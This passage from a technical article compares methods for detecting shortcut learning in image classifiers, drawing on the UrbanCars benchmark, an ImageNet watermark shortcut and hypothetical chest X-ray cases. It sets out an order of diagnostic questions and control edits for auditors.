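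| Single | Yes: the usual benchmark (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes, if recorded (E) |
| Several | Partly: some methods allow only one, and a strong one can hide others (A) | Yes, with joint edits (A) | Often: separate groups for separate cues (E) | Yes: found both of two recorded shortcuts (E) |

A "yes" means at least one method in the family can do it, but not necessarily all. In the causal column, a "yes" means the method found a spurious correlation that a network could use. The tester still has to check whether the trained network uses it.

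### Few studies compare the families

Readers can't use the table to rank the families, because the experiments behind it used different data, models and measures of success. In 2024, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reported that researchers rarely compare methods in comparable settings. Many studies use the same few datasets but assume different annotations and correlation strengths.

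More recent comparisons only partly fill this gap. Rane and colleagues' tests of ICON excluded methods that use training losses or edit the input. Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods on nine versions of their datasets, but SpRAy was the only detector. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compared an edit-based procedure with methods that use group labels, but its main results are the accuracies of the repaired models, which can be high because of good detection or good retraining. None of these studies tests detectors from all four families on the same shortcuts.

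A fair test could extend the design Adebayo and colleagues used for heatmaps, with one model that relies on a planted cue and one that doesn't. Without the second model, a method that flags every correlated feature would get a perfect score.

### What each family needs and delivers

The second kind of failure depends on the tester's situation.

| | Model utility | Perturbation | Explanation-based | Causal |
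|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to training | Usually, for early outputs or losses | Not for input edits, but ShorT retrains the model | Not usually, but most methods need the network's internals; OSCAR also trains two extra models | Not for detection, which uses the data |
| Labels for the feature | No, though developers often tune with them | Not for an edit, but ShorT needs recorded values | Not for heatmaps, but concept scores need them | Yes, for the attributes under test |
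| Several environments | No, except for the comparison of shared information | No | No | Only for the test for a hidden common cause |
| Human time | Little until someone has to name a group | Much for choosing and checking edits, little for frequency searches | Much, to interpret maps, groups or neurons | Much, to justify the assumed graph |
| Result | A split of the samples or a warning | The size of a feature's effect on the model | A location, a group of images or a named concept | A feature's effect on the label, or evidence of a spurious correlation or hidden cause |

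The entries for human time depend on how a method presents its results. Looking at 10,000 heatmaps for ten seconds each would take about 28 hours. If clustering sorts them into ten groups and a person views 20 from each at the same pace, the review takes about 33 minutes, but it can miss a cue that never forms its own group.

Some methods produce results that combine two columns. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) divides images into named segments, such as grass or a watermark, looks for segments whose replacement changes the predicted class, and lists how often this happens for each name. An entry of 24.5% for "watermark" means that replacing the watermark changed the class in about a quarter of the images. The table gives both a name and a measure of the effect, but only for features the program can recognise as segments, which would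 exclude a colour cast.

### Several shortcuts at once

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars because most earlier benchmarks contained only one shortcut. The task is to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the label in 95% of the training images, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two correlations are independent, so both cues match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images and both mismatch in 0.25%. The training set has 4,000 images per class, according to the paper's supplement, so only 20 of the 8,000 images have both an unusual background and an unusual object.

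Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects this last group, so it can't show which cue a model uses. Li and colleagues instead measure how far accuracy falls below its usual level in three cases: with an unusual background, with an unusual object, and with both. A model that uses only the background would have a usual accuracy of 95%, which would fall by 95 points with an unusual background and rise by five with an unusual object. A model that uses only the object would show the reverse, yet both models would have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

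Li and colleagues found that many methods for reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another. A model can therefore do well on a test for the repaired shortcut even though the repair has made it worse in other cases.

Alavi explains the effect with a linear model in which each feature adds or subtracts evidence. If a feature agrees with the label with probability p, its strength is:

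s = log(p / (1 − p))

The score for the correct label is the strength of the relevant feature, plus the strengths of the shortcuts that fit the label, minus the strengths of those that contradict it. The prediction is correct when the score is positive. Suppose the relevant feature is right 90% of the time, which gives it a strength of 2.20, and each of the two shortcuts is right 95% of the time, which gives each a strength of 2.94. The table shows the resulting scores for the groups in UrbanCars, for images in which the car itself indicates the correct label.

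| Background | Object | Training images | Score before repair | Score after removing the object's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 7,220 | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Unusual | Usual | 380 | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Usual | Unusual | 380 | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Both unusual | | 20 | −3.69 | −0.75 |

Before the repair, the model correctly classifies a city car on a country road because the fire hydrant cancels out the background. After the repair, it gets the same picture wrong. The background's weight hasn't changed, so the wider accuracy gap doesn't show that the model relies more on the background. Swapping the background in a picture would change the score by 2 × 2.94 = 5.89 both before and after the repair. The gap between groups also depends on the other cues, so an auditor who wants to compare reliance on one cue should edit that cue.

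In simulations of this model, accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons. Alavi reports changes in the predicted directions for deep networks too, although they are not linear. When only half of the training inputs were edited in the simulations, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred, so a partial repair may hide the effect.

A tester who counts flipped predictions can miss two shortcuts when either one is enough to keep the prediction correct, as with the signature and the water background, but can still detect them from changes in the score. Suppose a positive score gives the correct prediction, and the relevant feature contributes 2 and two shortcuts contribute 1.5 each, for a score of 5. Reversing either shortcut lowers the score to 2, so the prediction stays correct. Reversing both lowers it to −1. A tester who reverses one at a time would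 see no flips, but would see the score fall by 3 each time. Alavi observed flip counts failing in this way in experiments on a network that distinguished cats from dogs, with four planted shortcuts.

Joint edits solve the same problem if the images allow them. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes three clean edits for UrbanCars. The first replaces the background and leaves the car and the object unchanged. The second removes the object and restores the background behind it, and the third makes both changes in the same image. The layers exist separately, so no program has to guess what was behind the object, as it would with an ordinary photograph.

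How two shortcuts interact in a real network is less clear. *MiMu* (2025), which studies transformers, hypothesizes that adding a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one, so that its performance falls somewhere in between. It leaves the interaction for further research.

### A watermark that appeared only in the training data

Li and colleagues also found a watermark shortcut in ImageNet, which has other shortcuts such as texture and background. Many training photographs of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and heatmaps of a ResNet-50 highlighted it. The validation photographs of cartons had no watermark, and the network classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images.

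To confirm the finding, the team put a similar transparent watermark on every validation image. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average and carton accuracy rose by 26.7. CLIP models, trained on hundreds of millions of web images or more, also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. These models date from 2023 or earlier.

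The rise in the predicted probability of "carton" is better evidence of the carton shortcut than the drop in accuracy. Over all images, the ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, while its accuracy fell by 26.7 points. This suggests that many of the new mistakes were other wrong labels, perhaps because the watermark covered part of the object. A tester who looked only at the drop in accuracy would probably overestimate the shortcut.

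The same benchmark shows that two reasonable measures can give opposite results for the same repair. When the watermark appeared, a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures lost 17.3 points of accuracy, less than the ordinary network. But its accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network, so by that measure it was more sensitive to the watermark.

### An order of questions

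Some questions rule out many methods at no cost, so it makes sense to ask them before running anything.

1. **What can the tester reach?** Someone who can only send inputs to a finished model has to edit inputs or compare errors. With the network's internals, heatmaps and concept scores become possible. Early losses require access to training.
2. **Does anyone suspect a feature?** If so, the quickest test is to change it and measure the model's score. A search would only delay this.
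3. **What did people record when they collected the data?** A list of hospitals, scanners and dates allows a tester to compare accuracy between them within each class. It can also reveal cues that no one could see.
4. **Could the shortcut be perfect?** A tester who doesn't know the shortcut can't know whether it has exceptions. A failed search for exceptions is therefore weak evidence that the model is sound, and the tester should also use a method that doesn't need them, such as heatmaps.
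5. **Could a person recognise the cue?** If it may be faint or spread over the whole input, frequency searches and recorded attributes are better choices than more heatmaps.
6. **Is the feature irrelevant to the task?** Someone who understands the task has to answer this. Causal methods help if there is a defensible account of how the labels and features arose.

After finding one shortcut, the tester should repeat the search, ideally on a model that no longer uses the first. Alavi proves that, for the linear model, repeatedly removing the feature with the largest effect on the score finds shortcuts in order of strength. This works only if every shortcut is on the list of candidates.

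The second method should not share the first one's weakness. LfF and SPARE both need exceptions to the shortcut, so if one finds nothing, the same result from the other adds little. The table lists more useful checks.

| First result | What may be wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A group of samples with high losses | They may be difficult or mislabelled | Use the images and heatmaps to name a cue, then edit it |
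| A heatmap or concept score that points to a cue | The model may not use the cue | Edit the cue and measure the change in the score |
| An edit that changes predictions | The edited input may look strange to the model | Make the same kind of edit without changing the cue |
| A causal test that flags an attribute | The trained model may ignore it | Edit the attribute in the model's input |
| Nothing | The shortcut may be perfect, invisible or unrecorded | Test on data from another source |

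For the third check, Alavi recommends a placebo that uses the same operation as the test. When testing whether a model relies on water, for example, the tester should also replace one lake with another. Cropping the picture would be a poor control, because extreme scores tend to shift after any large change to a picture.

The tester should also inspect a random sample of edits by hand. If some of them accidentally changed the relevant feature, the flip rate on the good edits is at most:

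(flip rate on all accepted edits) / (1 − share of bad edits)

With 8% flips and at most 10% bad edits, this limit is 8.9%. The formula doesn't give the direction of the error, and the true rate could be much lower if the bad edits caused most of the flips.

One version of Alavi's procedure automates several of these steps. A vision-language model captions images that are difficult for the classifier and images it classifies most confidently. Another language model turns the differences between the two sets into guesses such as "water in the background". The program then edits the guessed feature and tests whether the score changes more than it does with placebo edits.

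When the program could choose from a library of exact edits for the benchmark, it selected the right ones, and the repaired models outperformed methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. With generated edits, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. The combination seems promising, though an auditor of hospital data would have to rely on generated edits.

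### X-rays with a marker that has exceptions

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays for training, half of them positive for a disease. A small marker in the corner appears in 95% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. The conflicting samples are 250 positives without the marker and 250 negatives with it. A model that uses only the marker is right 95% of the time.

If nobody suspects the marker and the engineers control the training, a utility method is a good place to start. In SPARE's theory, the marker's influence grows faster than that of the disease features if its squared magnitude is more than about 1.1 times theirs. This threshold is the 5,000 samples in a class divided by the difference in the marker's counts, 4,750 − 250 = 4,500. If the marker exceeds the threshold, clustering the outputs from the first epochs should separate roughly 250 images in each class from the rest.

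People should look at the negative class first, because its unusual images all have a marker, which is easier to spot than a missing marker in the unusual positives. Some of the exceptions in both classes will probably be mislabelled, as in Waterbirds.

Editing the images is the best check on this result. The tester erases the marker from new positive images and pastes it onto new negative ones, then makes equally large edits in another corner as a control. If erasing the marker flips 40% of the positive predictions and the control edits flip 3%, the marker has a large effect on the model's predictions.

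If a radiologist already suspects the marker, the engineers can skip the clustering and start by comparing accuracy on held-out X-rays with and without the marker. In a held-out set of 2,000 with the same proportions, only 50 positives lack the marker. If the model is right on 70% of them, the standard error is about 6.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a drop from 98% to 70%, but not a drop of five points. Editing the marker out of images gives a more precise answer because it can use all 950 positives that have the marker.

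A causal test would also be possible if someone had recorded the marker. Zheng and Makar's method needs a network that predicts the marker with an error rate below the smallest group's share, which is 2.5% here. That should be achievable for a clear marker in a fixed corner. The engineers would still need the edit to learn about their model.

### X-rays with a marker that has no exceptions

Now suppose the marker appears in all 5,000 positives and none of the negatives. A model that uses only the marker classifies every training image correctly, and every held-out image from the same collection, so LfF, SPARE and FACTS have no exceptions to find. A record of the marker would match the diagnosis in every image, so neither ICON nor a conditional independence test could separate the two.

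Heatmaps become the better first method because every positive image contains the marker and the marker has a clear location. Images with the marker are not outliers, so the tester should look at what is typical of the positive class. Heatmaps can also highlight a marker that the model ignores, so a highlighted marker is only a suspected shortcut until the tester checks it by editing the marker.

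If a model uses only the marker, erasing it from all positives lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, because the model now calls every X-ray negative. Pasting the marker onto all the negatives as well lowers accuracy to zero. A model that also uses the lungs might make no new mistakes when the marker is erased, even if its score for the correct label falls from, say, 3.5 to 0.5. Here again, the score is more informative than the number of changed predictions.

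If the heatmaps are unclear, the hospital could generate counterfactuals. Delzer and Bender describe a repair method called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), in which a program alters an image until the model's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the true class has changed as well. If only the marker is different, the X-ray keeps its original label and joins the training data as one of the missing exceptions. The share of alterations that the expert accepts also measures the problem. If 70 out of 100 altered X-rays show no change in the disease, the model's criteria for the disease differ from the radiologist's in those 70 cases.

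Of the five repair methods that Delzer and Bender compared, only CFKD can work when the minority groups are empty. It also had the highest average accuracy over the groups in six of nine dataset versions, although all of these versions contained some minority-group examples. The results may be optimistic, because a second network trained on balanced data replaced the expert. On one version of the breast tissue images, CFKD left the average unchanged at 75.4%.

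### X-rays with scanner noise over the whole image

Finally, suppose all the positives come from a scanner that leaves faint noise over the whole image instead of a marker, and all the negatives come from a scanner that doesn't. The utility methods still have no exceptions to test the model on. Heatmaps no longer help much either, because a map that covers both lungs could mean that the model uses the disease or the noise on top of it.

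The hospital's records are now the best starting point, because a table of diagnoses by scanner would reveal the correlation before anyone trained a model. If the records are missing, a frequency search might detect the noise, but only if the noise is concentrated in part of the spectrum. Even then, the search would not show that the noise came from the scanner.

Adding the scanner's noise to the negatives is a safer test than removing it from the positives, because a denoising program could also smooth away fine signs of disease. The noise could come from a scan of a uniform test object. As a control, the tester adds artificial noise of the same strength with a different pattern. If the scanner's noise turns 60% of negative predictions positive and the artificial noise turns 8%, the model responds to something specific to that scanner. If both turn about 60%, the model may do badly on noisy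 images in general.

ShorT would not be a good substitute here, even though it avoids editing the X-rays. It would have to reduce the network's information about the scanner, but the scanner and the diagnosis have identical labels in this dataset, so the same training would also reduce its information about the diagnosis.

The choice changes again if the noise follows the marker's original proportions, with 500 exceptions. Early clustering could then work as well as it did for the marker, because a network's losses don't depend on whether people can see the cue. But a radiologist looking at the unusual negatives would see nothing they have in common, so the engineers should compare the groups with the scanner records. If 240 of 250 flagged negatives came from the noisy scanner, against 10 of the other 4,750, the records would show that the scanner is what the flagged images share. Adding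 the noise to other negatives would then show how much the model depends on it.

Without records, the engineers would have a suspicious group they couldn't identify. They could still collect X-rays of healthy and sick patients from a third scanner and see whether accuracy falls. If it did, they would know not to trust the model on that scanner, but they wouldn't know whether the noise was the cause. Scanning some patients on both machines would separate the scanner's effect from differences between patients, but the repeated X-rays would expose those patients to more radiation.
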